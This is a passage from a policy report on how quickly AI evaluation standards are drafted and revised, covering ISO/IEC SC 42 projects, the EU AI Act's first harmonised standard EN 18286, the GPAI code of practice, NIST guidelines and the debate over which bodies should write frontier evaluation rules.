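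Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method and compare results, does not count towards the 36 months. A committee that wanted to check whether independent evaluators could reproduce an AI test could therefore take longer than that, and the model being tested would age in the meantime.

ISO has also sorted projects into tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, from approval of the proposal to publication. An ISO planning chart that predates the 2026 Directives gives a committee 11 months to prepare its enquiry draft on the 24-month track and 23 months on the 36-month track. Both tracks then allow 13 months for document preparation, translation, voting, comments and publication, so choosing the 24-month track shortens only the committee's own drafting time.

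Under the 2026 Directives, each committee sets target dates for its projects within the overall limit. In July 2026, *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list from the American standards body ANSI, still labelled new proposals with 24- and 36-month tracks.

### Reviews and revisions

Under the older rules, ISO members held a systematic review of each International Standard at least every five years and voted on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The 2026 Directives replace that schedule with stability dates, one of the main changes listed in the Japanese briefing *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026). A stability date is the year until which the committee expects a document to stay unchanged. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away. The committee can choose an earlier date if it expects the subject to change soon.

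At the start of the year in which a document's stability date falls, ISO and the IEC consult all national bodies, which collect opinions from industry and other users. A working group or the committee's secretariat recommends what to do. The committee then decides whether to confirm the document, start a revision or amendment, or withdraw it.

After a committee confirms a standard, the next stability date can be up to 12 years away. A standard could be published in 2027, confirmed in 2032 and not require another review until 2044. Reviews every five years would have required at least two in between. The longer interval would suit a standard for screw threads, but an AI standards committee short of experts might confirm an old test method because nobody had volunteered to rewrite it, and the method could then stay in place for another decade.

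The five years are a maximum. A committee can start a revision whenever it considers a change necessary, even while the existing project is still at the enquiry stage, and it can also bring the stability date forward. However, companies may resist frequent changes, because stability dates are meant to let them rely on a text for a known period.

A decision to revise a standard only starts a new project. The committee can skip the proposal ballot, but the new text must go through the other stages and has the same 36 months to reach approval. If a committee waited five years before deciding to revise a standard, used the full 36 months and then needed 24 weeks for the final vote and publication, the first edition would remain current for almost eight and a half years.

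### Quicker documents and smaller changes

Committees can publish other kinds of document with fewer steps. The table compares the main ones with an International Standard.

| Document | Required vote on the text | Majority | Can it contain requirements? | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 12-week enquiry, usually followed by a 6-week final vote | two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | yes | first stability date within 5 years; later ones up to 12 years after each confirmation |
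| Technical specification | 8 weeks | two-thirds of participating members' votes | yes | same as an International Standard |
| Publicly available specification | 8 weeks | more than half of participating members' votes | yes | conversion or withdrawal within 6 years |
| Technical report | 8 weeks | more than half of participating members' votes | no | same as an International Standard |

A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a project whose members cannot agree on a full standard in time. It does not require an enquiry among all national bodies, so it has less international support. Committees may publish competing specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. This could be useful in AI evaluation, where experts may agree that a test is needed but disagree about the best scaffold.

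A publicly available specification needs even less agreement. A committee can use one to meet an urgent need or to adopt a document that another organisation has published. For an existing document, the chair can start the eight-week ballot without a separate committee vote. An evaluation guide from an outside body could therefore become an ISO/IEC document within months if its owner and the committee agreed. The committee cannot keep confirming the specification indefinitely, because it must be converted or withdrawn after at most six years. A technical report also takes an eight-week ballot, but it contains only information, so a company cannot be asked to comply with it.

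An amendment changes part of a standard and leaves the rest closed to comment, but the amended part still goes through the same stages as a revision. A June 2026 copy of ISO's work programme for SC 42 listed amendments that would add generative AI to two basic standards from 2022, one on AI terminology and one on machine learning systems. Both amendments had finished their enquiry votes, but neither was complete, and SC 42 had already registered a second amendment to each standard. ISO and the IEC allow only two amendments to a document, so a third change would require a new edition.

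Corrections are faster, but committees may use them only to fix errors and ambiguities, not to update outdated information. A committee can also answer an urgent question about how to apply a standard within four weeks of accepting the question, as long as the answer adds no new requirements.

ISO and the IEC can appoint a maintenance agency for documents that need frequent changes, or keep the content in a database with its own procedures. An AI evaluation standard could use such a database for its test items, which become outdated fastest, and leave the format and scoring rules in the main text. The committee would still have to keep the new items secret.

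### AI testing standards by date

SC 42's total output has grown quickly, but individual projects still take years. In December 2020 it had published 6 documents and had 22 in development. By July 2026 it had published 44 and had 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. That is a net gain of about seven published documents a year, including technical specifications and reports.

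One of the earlier documents, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, covers how to measure a machine learning model's performance at classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. BSI's *ART/1*, a list of the British AI committee's work, dates the UK edition to 31 October 2022. SC 42 is replacing this technical specification with a full International Standard, ISO/IEC 4213, which adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation.

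AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC AWI 4213* (2024) lists the replacement as being at the pre-draft stage on 8 July 2024. It became an enquiry draft on 29 May 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) from ISS, the Serbian standards body. DIN, the German standards body, issued the draft that July (*ISO/IEC DIS 4213*, 2026), when the 2022 specification was almost four years old. The finished standard will be of limited use for frontier evaluation because none of its four kinds of task requires a model to write an open-ended answer or act over many steps.

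ISO and the IEC can start revising a standard soon after publishing it, as they did with ISO/IEC 25059, which gives developers and testers a common set of terms for the qualities of an AI system. National bodies voted on the enquiry draft of the first edition from 12 July to 4 October 2022, according to the draft's cover (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO and the IEC published the standard on 28 June 2023, almost nine months after the vote closed. They marked it for revision four months later, on 31 October 2023, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 25059:2023* (2023).

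The revision itself has been much slower. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 25059* gives 6 March 2024 as the start of the project. Comments on the committee draft closed on 21 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 25059* (2025), and the 12-week enquiry ballot opened on 18 December, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2025). In July 2026, almost 33 months after the decision to revise, the second edition was still in development, so the first edition remained current even though the committee had decided to revise it long before any five-year deadline.

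ISO/IEC 23282, on the evaluation of natural language processing systems, is closer to current work on language models. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 23282* (2025) describes a draft that defines evaluation methods and explains how to choose, carry out and interpret them. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026) adds that the draft contains requirements for using particular metrics and for the technical resources involved. According to the German record, the project began on 2 February 2024 and the standard is also planned for adoption as a European standard. Comments on the committee draft closed in December 2025. Finland opened its comment period on the enquiry draft on 6 September 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026) from SFS, the Finnish standards body.

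These records make it possible to compare the time limits with actual drafting times, at least up to the enquiry stage.

| Project | Earliest project date | Enquiry milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ISO/IEC 25059, second edition | 6 March 2024 | ballot opened 18 December 2025 | 21 months |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | 8 July 2024 | draft registered 29 May 2026 | 23 months |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | 2 February 2024 | Finnish comment period opened 6 September 2026 | 31 months |

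On ISO's 36-month chart, the enquiry ballot opens after about 26 months. The revision of 25059 was about five months ahead of schedule and 23282 about five months behind. The chart puts registration of the draft at about month 24, so ISO/IEC 4213 was roughly on time. Three projects are too few to establish the committee's usual speed, and the milestones are not identical. The sample also leaves out projects the committee cancelled, so it may make drafting look more reliable than it is. Still, all three projects took at least 21 months to get from their start to the enquiry stage.

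The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals directly with testing AI. Part 2 gives requirements and guidance for applying an existing series of software testing standards to AI systems, with tests chosen according to risk, according to *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) from SCC, the Canadian standards body. Part 2 entered the publication stage on 5 August 2025, as ISS's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025) shows, and came out on 2 November, so publication alone took about three months. Part 3, on verification and validation, was at the approval stage in June 2026.

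Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025) describes guidance, meant for every type of AI system, on identifying risks and ways to attack a system, planning and running the tests, and reporting the findings. SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025, and ISO still listed it at the first step of the preparatory stage 14 months later.

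Part 8 covers generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text, such as chatbots and code generators. In June 2026, it was at the same early step as Part 7. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* sets out the original proposal, which covers quality and safety assessment, the interpretation of results, and documentation. Testers would combine benchmarks with red teaming. The red teaming would be limited to attacks through prompts, excluding methods such as data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data).

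The proposal draws on leading practice, citing UK AISI's Inspect software and joint tests by government AI institutes in November 2024 and February 2025. It does not mention human uplift trials or long agentic tasks, although leading evaluators were already using both when SC 42 began the work.

Part 8's proposers also decided not to fix quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. They want the specification to state what an assessment should achieve and which concerns it should cover. A specification written this way should stay useful longer than one that names a scaffold or a question set. But one laboratory might try 50 prompts and another 50,000, and an inspector would need some other basis for deciding whether 50 were enough.

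## How harmonised standards for the EU AI Act were drafted

A late harmonised standard causes more trouble than a late ISO or IEC standard. When an ISO or IEC standard is late, most companies keep using their existing methods, but companies planned to follow harmonised standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first harmonised standard gained legal effect in October 2026, about 41 months after the European Commission's first request. By then, lawmakers had postponed the duties it supports.

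### From request to legal effect

The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission asks one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations to write standards for a law. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts appointed by the national standards bodies write the drafts in working groups.

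The European Commission monitors the drafting. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain what the Act requires and point out problems that could later stop a standard from gaining legal effect, but they cannot vote. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

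A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment through a national body. Normally the committee then revises the text, and the national members hold a formal vote on the final version. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

A published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first assesses whether the standard properly covers the legal requirements, and cites it if it does. If it doesn't, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The European Parliament or a member state can object even after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

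A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, must have a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act. Such a system consists of organised procedures for designing, checking and monitoring the product. If the company follows the standard on quality management, an authority must presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The company may use a different system, but then it must show that the system meets Article 17. In either case, it must separately meet Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the software itself, including its accuracy.

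The Commission assesses standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. Its requirements should concern the product, not the provider's competence or resources.

Those criteria would be hard to apply to frontier evaluations. A rule requiring a fixed prompt and scaffold would satisfy them, but would soon be out of date. A rule that evaluators must have skilled staff and enough time to elicit a model's best performance would last longer, but it concerns the evaluator's competence and resources. The Commission seems to allow exceptions. The draft standard on quality management had clauses on both competence and resources, and the Commission later cited the finished standard, probably because Article 17 regulates how a provider organises its work.

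### The missed deadline and the new dates

The table counts calendar months from the first request.

| Date | Event | Months since first request |
|---|---|---:|
| May 2023 | Commission makes its first request | 0 |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 15 |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts | 21 |
| April 2025 | original deadline for the standards | 23 |
| June 2025 | Commission replaces the request | 25 |
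| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | 29 |
| July 2026 | lawmakers' postponement of high-risk duties enters into force | 38 |
| October 2026 | Commission cites the first standard | 41 |
| December 2027 | first group of high-risk duties applies | 55 |
| August 2028 | remaining high-risk duties apply | 63 |

JTC 21 began work on the request more than a year before the Act entered into force, while lawmakers were still negotiating the text. The 41 months therefore include a period when the committee could not know exactly what its standards had to cover. Counting from the Act's entry into force in August 2024 gives about 26 months.

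Some of the guidance on the Act came later still. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), the Commission's consultation on how to report serious incidents closed on 7 November 2025. By then, JTC 21 had finished a draft of the quality management standard that included a clause on reporting these incidents.

About a dozen officials took part in the February 2025 review, two months before the original deadline. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Such basic problems suggest that the committee was far from finishing.

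JTC 21 had to write a separate standard for Article 17 because the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. Using that standard, which ISO and the IEC published in 2023 on managing AI within an organisation, could have saved time, but the Commission found that it had a different purpose and a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as anything that could affect an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21's draft does include a table that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

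In June 2025, after the deadline had passed, the Commission replaced its request to match the final text of the Act. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. That was too late for the Act's original timetable, under which duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, would have applied from 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law would have followed a year later.

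Lawmakers postponed those dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The recitals of the amending law mention the delayed preparation of standards. Without the change, the first duties would have applied ten weeks before the first standard gained legal effect.

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but some standards may still be missing in December 2027. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps, which would help companies understand their duties but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

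### What the emergency measures gave up

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. In that case, the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

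Suppose a national body points out during the enquiry that a draft requires a test that no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Under the normal procedure, the committee could replace the test before the formal vote. Under the emergency measures, if the draft has enough support, CEN and CENELEC can publish it with the outdated test. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, but that version also needs an enquiry, and the Commission has to assess and cite it. Until then, companies could rely on a test that the committee already knows is weak.

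Another disadvantage of a small drafting group is that most of the committee sees the text only when it is nearly finished, so an expert who disagrees with the whole approach has little chance of changing it. In response to concerns about openness, CEN and CENELEC said that the working groups would still receive each draft for final comments and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also called the measures exceptional and temporary.

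That reply is more convincing about who can comment than about what happens to the comments. An open enquiry gives people much less influence if the committee can postpone its answers until the next edition. But the alternative might have been no standard at all when the duties began, and even an imperfect standard gives companies more to work with than the text of the Act alone.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that work on the standards had "accelerated significantly" since December, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the drafting group and how much to approaching deadlines. At that time, the Commission had just reviewed a technical report explaining how all the planned standards fit together, and the report was about to go to public enquiry.

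### EN 18286, the first standard

The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was the first to complete the process. The draft that JTC 21 sent to enquiry is dated October 2025, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that includes part of the text. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). They had published it by 30 July, when their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced it.

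Sources disagree on when the standard was approved. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, says that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, but that date may refer to a later administrative step. The June date is more reliable because it comes from CEN and CENELEC themselves, and the catalogue entry also lists the approval stage as closing on 11 June.

It is less clear whether the members held a formal vote. The catalogue calls the stage that closed on 11 June "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", which suggests that they did. But it lists the same start and end date for that stage, and the catalogue may use the same label when a standard skips the vote.

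The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The standard's content age at that point, meaning the time since its technical content was last open to substantive change, depends on whether the members voted on a revised draft. If they skipped the vote and left the enquiry comments for the next edition, the content was essentially that of the October 2025 draft, about 12 months old. If JTC 21 revised the draft and the members then voted on it, the content could have been only a few months older than the approval, which came four months before citation. Even on the shorter estimate, a standard that named a particular AI test would have been several months behind when it took effect.

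Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act and confirms that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Article 17 duty does not apply until December 2027, so companies have almost 14 months to put the standard into practice.

Forty-one months is fairly quick for a European standard. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would cut the average development time from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Those averages may not have the same start and end points as the 41 months. Still, even if the reform worked as intended, an average standard would probably take longer than EN 18286 did with its emergency measures. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and allow more use of alternative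 technical specifications, but the Parliament and the member states have yet to consider it.

### Who can see the drafting

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy in JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also argued that large technology companies had too much influence. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and pointed out that the committee's choices were partly technical and partly about how much protection people should have.

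The dispute depends on when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Under the two bodies' code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who else attended or whom those people represented.

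On industry influence, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is weak evidence that influence is balanced. Some independent experts may be consultants with industry clients, and the complaint called for them to disclose such ties. A headcount also doesn't show who does most of the writing. In its own evaluation of European standardisation, the Commission found that groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests struggle with the length of the work and the cost of taking part. A large company can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for three years.

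The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups to the committee. Under those rules, experts who work for AI providers would have to leave, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. Publishing members' affiliations would avoid that loss and, for a standard that contains an AI test, would let outsiders see whether the developers who wrote the test had models that were likely to pass it. Published minutes could also help later committees decide whether an earlier committee's reason for choosing a threshold still applies.

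In a letter dated 30 April (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's efforts to include more groups. But she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her decisions are not legally binding, so any change depends on the Commission and the standards organisations.

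### What the standards cover

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work. The enquiry draft covers staff responsibilities, documentation, data management, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. The clause closest to evaluation, on verification and validation, fills only about one of the draft's more than 50 pages. The draft has no normative references, which are other documents that a provider must follow to comply with it.

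A provider could therefore replace all its tests without waiting for a new edition of EN 18286, as long as it planned and documented the change. This should help the standard last, but it also means two providers could follow it and test their products very differently.

Management standards are also easier to draft than test methods in at least one respect. Many of the draft's definitions come from a common text that ISO uses for all its management standards, so JTC 21 started with an agreed vocabulary, which it lacked for many other subjects. The risk management standard, prEN 18228 (the "pr" marks a draft), was still a working draft when EN 18286 went to enquiry.

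JTC 21's draft prEN 18281 is closer to evaluation practice. It covers evaluation methods for computer vision systems, which interpret images. Such tests typically compare a system's answers with labels people have given to a set of images, so they are more like static question sets than agentic tasks. ISO/IEC 23282, which is also planned as a European standard, would cover evaluation methods for language systems.

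None of these standards is aimed at frontier models, but a frontier model can come within their scope if a company builds a high-risk product on it. The maker of the job-applicant software, for example, has the same duties whether it uses its own small model or one of the most capable available. It would test how the software treats applicants, but nobody would run a human uplift trial to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Act deals with that kind of risk in its rules for general-purpose models. The current request leaves those rules out, so the Commission would have to make a new request before a frontier evaluation method could become a harmonised standard.

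## Guidance documents with shorter revision cycles

Because there is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, people who evaluate frontier models rely on other documents, mainly an EU code of practice, draft NIST guidelines, advice from government AI institutes and industry reports. The publishers don't need the votes of 30 national standards bodies, so they can issue a document within months. There is little sign so far that they revise documents as quickly.

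### The EU code of practice

The code describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts released a first draft in November 2024 and the final version eight months later, in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but it has more legal weight than most voluntary guidance. Article 55 of the Act lets a developer use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give. The Commission's AI Office enforces compliance and can request information, require safeguards, take a model off the market or impose fines, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPAI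 Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI).

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the model in the test and not caused by a fault in the method, such as leaked questions. It has external validity if it can also be used to predict how the model would behave elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues criticise the external validity of Meta's safety tests of Llama 3. Meta tested whether the model would agree to produce harmful content, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

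An evaluator can apply all three requirements to a question set, an agentic task or a human uplift trial, so the requirements could outlast several changes of format. They do not specify which format to use.

The Act asks the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval. The code's text does not appear to have changed by November 2026, 16 months after publication. Instead, the Commission has explained parts of it. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* says that a taskforce of signatories and AI Office staff held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, and that the AI Office published a report on it 17 days later. The report clarified that developers can use data on how people use a model when they assess its risks after release. It also said that developers can cite marginal risk, the risk that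 a model adds to what already exists, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof.

In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a longer explanation of a single commitment, on who at a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It concentrates on the measure that most needs clarification and turns it into a detailed checklist. By then, companies had worked with the commitment for 15 months.

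The same commitment requires developers to provide the people responsible with enough staff, money, information and computing power. Good elicitation also needs these resources. The Commission's checklist would make it harder to include such a requirement in a harmonised standard.

### NIST's guidelines and "zero drafts"

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidelines on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. The guidelines cover how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by late November, ten months after the draft.

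NIST had promised guidelines on other types of evaluation, and on 24 November it published a draft on human uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used in the new name of NIST's AI centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October. The draft is open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February 2027.

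NIST's draft came almost three years after RAND and OpenAI published their biology trials in January 2024. Part of that wait may have been worthwhile. The largest public laboratory trial appeared in February 2026, the same month that METR's difficulties in finding developers willing to work without AI became public, and guidelines written in 2024 could not have covered either. But the gap also suggests that an agency with a quick publication procedure can still be slow to take up a subject.

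NIST's quicker procedure is less open than ISO's in one respect. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, whereas an ISO committee has to respond to every comment on a committee draft. A company that objects to a practice in the NIST guidelines may never learn why NIST kept it.

NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", proposed standards that it makes as complete as it can before handing them to a standards body. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and submits the text "at an advanced stage", according to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. It chose two of the four topics it first offered.

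One of the two is public documentation of AI datasets and models. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and the first draft at the end of July 2026, with comments open until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). More rounds of comment will follow before NIST submits the draft.

The time NIST takes to prepare a zero draft reduces the possible saving. Its project took 16 months to go from announcement to a first draft. On the ISO planning chart, the steps from enquiry draft to publication take another 13 months. Even if NIST had submitted its draft at once and a committee had accepted it without further drafting, the total would have been 29 months, seven months less than ISO's 36-month track and five months more than its 24-month track. A later zero draft may be faster, because NIST will not have to set up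 the process and select topics again.

For the other topic, testing, NIST plans a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, and has decided not to focus on specific test methods. Its detailed advice on benchmarks and uplift trials is in separate guidelines, which it can change without going through a standards body. If both projects continue this way, the formal standard will contain mostly principles, which go out of date slowly, and NIST will keep control of the detailed advice, which goes out of date faster.

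### Guidance from government institutes and industry

The government institutes' network published its best-practice document in July 2026, less than six months after NIST's draft of AI 800-2. The network could move quickly partly because it built on that draft. The document repeatedly refers readers to NIST's text for more detail, with links to the initial draft. If NIST removes a practice from the final guidelines, evaluators who follow those links may keep using it until the network updates its document.

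Most of the network's advice does not depend on particular tests. The network tells evaluators to check whether a benchmark has saturated before using it, and doesn't prescribe one for frontier models. It also recommends numbering the versions of an evaluation so that readers can tell a bug fix from a change of design. Both recommendations would still make sense after every question set used in 2022 had saturated. The network names Inspect and Moonshot as examples of evaluation software, but an evaluator could replace either and still follow the rest of the advice.

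The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports, such as *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describe what its member companies already do. The Forum needs agreement only among those companies, which know the newest methods first-hand and can describe them before outsiders have tried them. However, these companies also build the models being tested, so they have an interest in calling their existing practice sufficient. The reports have no legal force of their own, though a developer could cite one as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

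The table compares the public documents as they stood in late November 2026.

| Document | First public draft | Final version | Review date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | November 2024 | July 2025; apparently unrevised | no interval fixed in the AI Act | voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show compliance |
| NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026 | apparently none yet | none announced | none |
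| NIST guidelines on uplift | November 2026 | none yet | none announced | none |
| NIST zero draft on documentation | July 2026 | none yet | would depend on the standards body that adopts it | none |
| Institutes' network best practice | not applicable | July 2026 | none announced | none |

ISO's stability dates require a committee to review a first edition within five years. NIST and the network can revise their guidance at any time but have not committed to a date, so an organisation that loses funding or interest could leave an old document online indefinitely.

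### What "state of the art" requires

The "state of the art" clause in Article 55 of the AI Act allows developers' duties to change with evaluation practice, without an amendment. If the clause had applied in 2022, a developer could probably have met it with a good selection of static question sets. In 2026, a developer needs agentic tasks and serious elicitation to meet it, and for some risks may also need trials with human participants.

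But the clause doesn't define "state of the art". It could mean the best method anyone has demonstrated, or the methods most competent evaluators use. The difference is large for expensive tests such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which few evaluators could repeat. A developer might need such a trial to assess biological risk if the clause means the best method available, but a two-day planning exercise might be enough if it means normal competent practice.

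It is also unclear whether tests must be up to date when the developer runs them or when it releases the model. For example, a developer could have finished its agentic tests in June 2026, a month before OpenAI showed how much two ordinary settings could raise a score, and released its model in August. Its tests would have been up to date when it ran them but not when customers got the model. An authority could reasonably ask for new tests, and the developer could reasonably reply that it would never finish if every improvement in testing methods made it start again.

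An auditor has a harder job too. Checking compliance with a fixed protocol takes the protocol and the test records, but to check whether an evaluation was state of the art, the auditor also needs to know the field well, and two competent auditors may disagree. Large developers can employ specialists to follow the research and argue their case, but a smaller company may want to be told what to do.

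The leading developers also help define the state of the art, since they invent many of the methods and decide which to publish. If all of them cut back on a costly kind of test, an authority would find it harder to insist that good practice still included it. Independent evaluators and government institutes reduce this problem when they publish demanding methods of their own.

### Frequent revision or general rules

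Without such a clause, guidance writers have to choose between specific rules that they revise often and general rules that can stay in place for years.

Frequent revision takes time for both NIST and companies. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on one draft and 90 on another, so consultation alone would take between a sixth and a quarter of the year if it revised a document annually. NIST would then have to deal with the comments, and companies would have to change their procedures. Skipping consultation would be faster, but outsiders would have less chance to find mistakes. Each new edition could also prevent comparisons with older models.

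General rules avoid most of that work, but users and auditors must then interpret them. If a developer claimed that a few written questions about hacking had external validity, an authority that found the questions inadequate would have to argue the point with that developer, and again with the next one.

The EU is in practice combining the two. The code's text doesn't change, and the AI Office adds explanations when signatories raise problems. It can publish an explanation within weeks, without reopening the rest of the code. But a company has to keep up with the code, the reports of taskforce meetings and the occasional long study to find out what the authority expects. A company that wasn't at the meetings also had no say in those explanations. This arrangement still seems better suited to evaluation than either extreme, provided the AI Office keeps the current explanations in one place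 and dates them.

### Who should write the rules

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi of the University of Oxford argue that formal standards bodies should mostly leave the newest technical questions to others. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who use standards and people at competing organisations as well as people who write standards, since the writers have an interest in producing more of them. One interviewee said that some standards-writers see every problem as one for the ISO to solve.

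The interviewees thought international bodies had a good reputation, sound procedures and broad representation, but they were less positive about adoption. Some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, but most international AI standards had few users, partly because industry groups and government institutes were already producing documents on the same subjects. Interviewees also doubted that formal bodies could keep pace with the technology. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want these bodies to deal with well-established "trailing-edge" problems and form partnerships with newer, more agile organisations, which would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems. They hope a clear division of labour would also make it harder for governments and companies to pick whichever rules are most convenient.

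Their evidence comes from standards on fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it applies to all of AI. Fairness is in one way harder to standardize than most test methods, because countries disagree about what is fair. But fairness standards may be easier to keep current, since they do not have to be rewritten whenever a model learns to complete a longer task. The argument about speed is therefore probably stronger for frontier evaluation than for fairness.

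The most serious objection to having agile organisations write the specifications is that most countries would have no say in them, because the Frontier Model Forum represents developers and the government institutes' network has ten members. If a formal standard referred to such a specification, the organisation that wrote the specification could change what companies have to do without a vote. "Trailing-edge" is also a misleading guide to what belongs in a standard, because by the time everyone agreed on how to use MMLU, it could no longer separate the best models. It works better to divide the work by the layers of a method. Formal bodies could standardise the rule that final scores must come from unseen questions, since evaluators already accept that rule, and leave the questions and scaffolds to others.

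In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed a more centralised solution, in which a group of vetted, independent researchers inside the EU's AI institutions would maintain standards for evaluating general-purpose models. Their main reason was that a rigid standard can do harm, because models sometimes gain abilities abruptly and benchmark questions leak into training data. Besides the three qualities that the code now requires, they wanted evaluations to be portable, meaning that another organisation could run them on its own equipment without much extra engineering. This would help the AI Office repeat a developer's test instead of relying on the developer's report.

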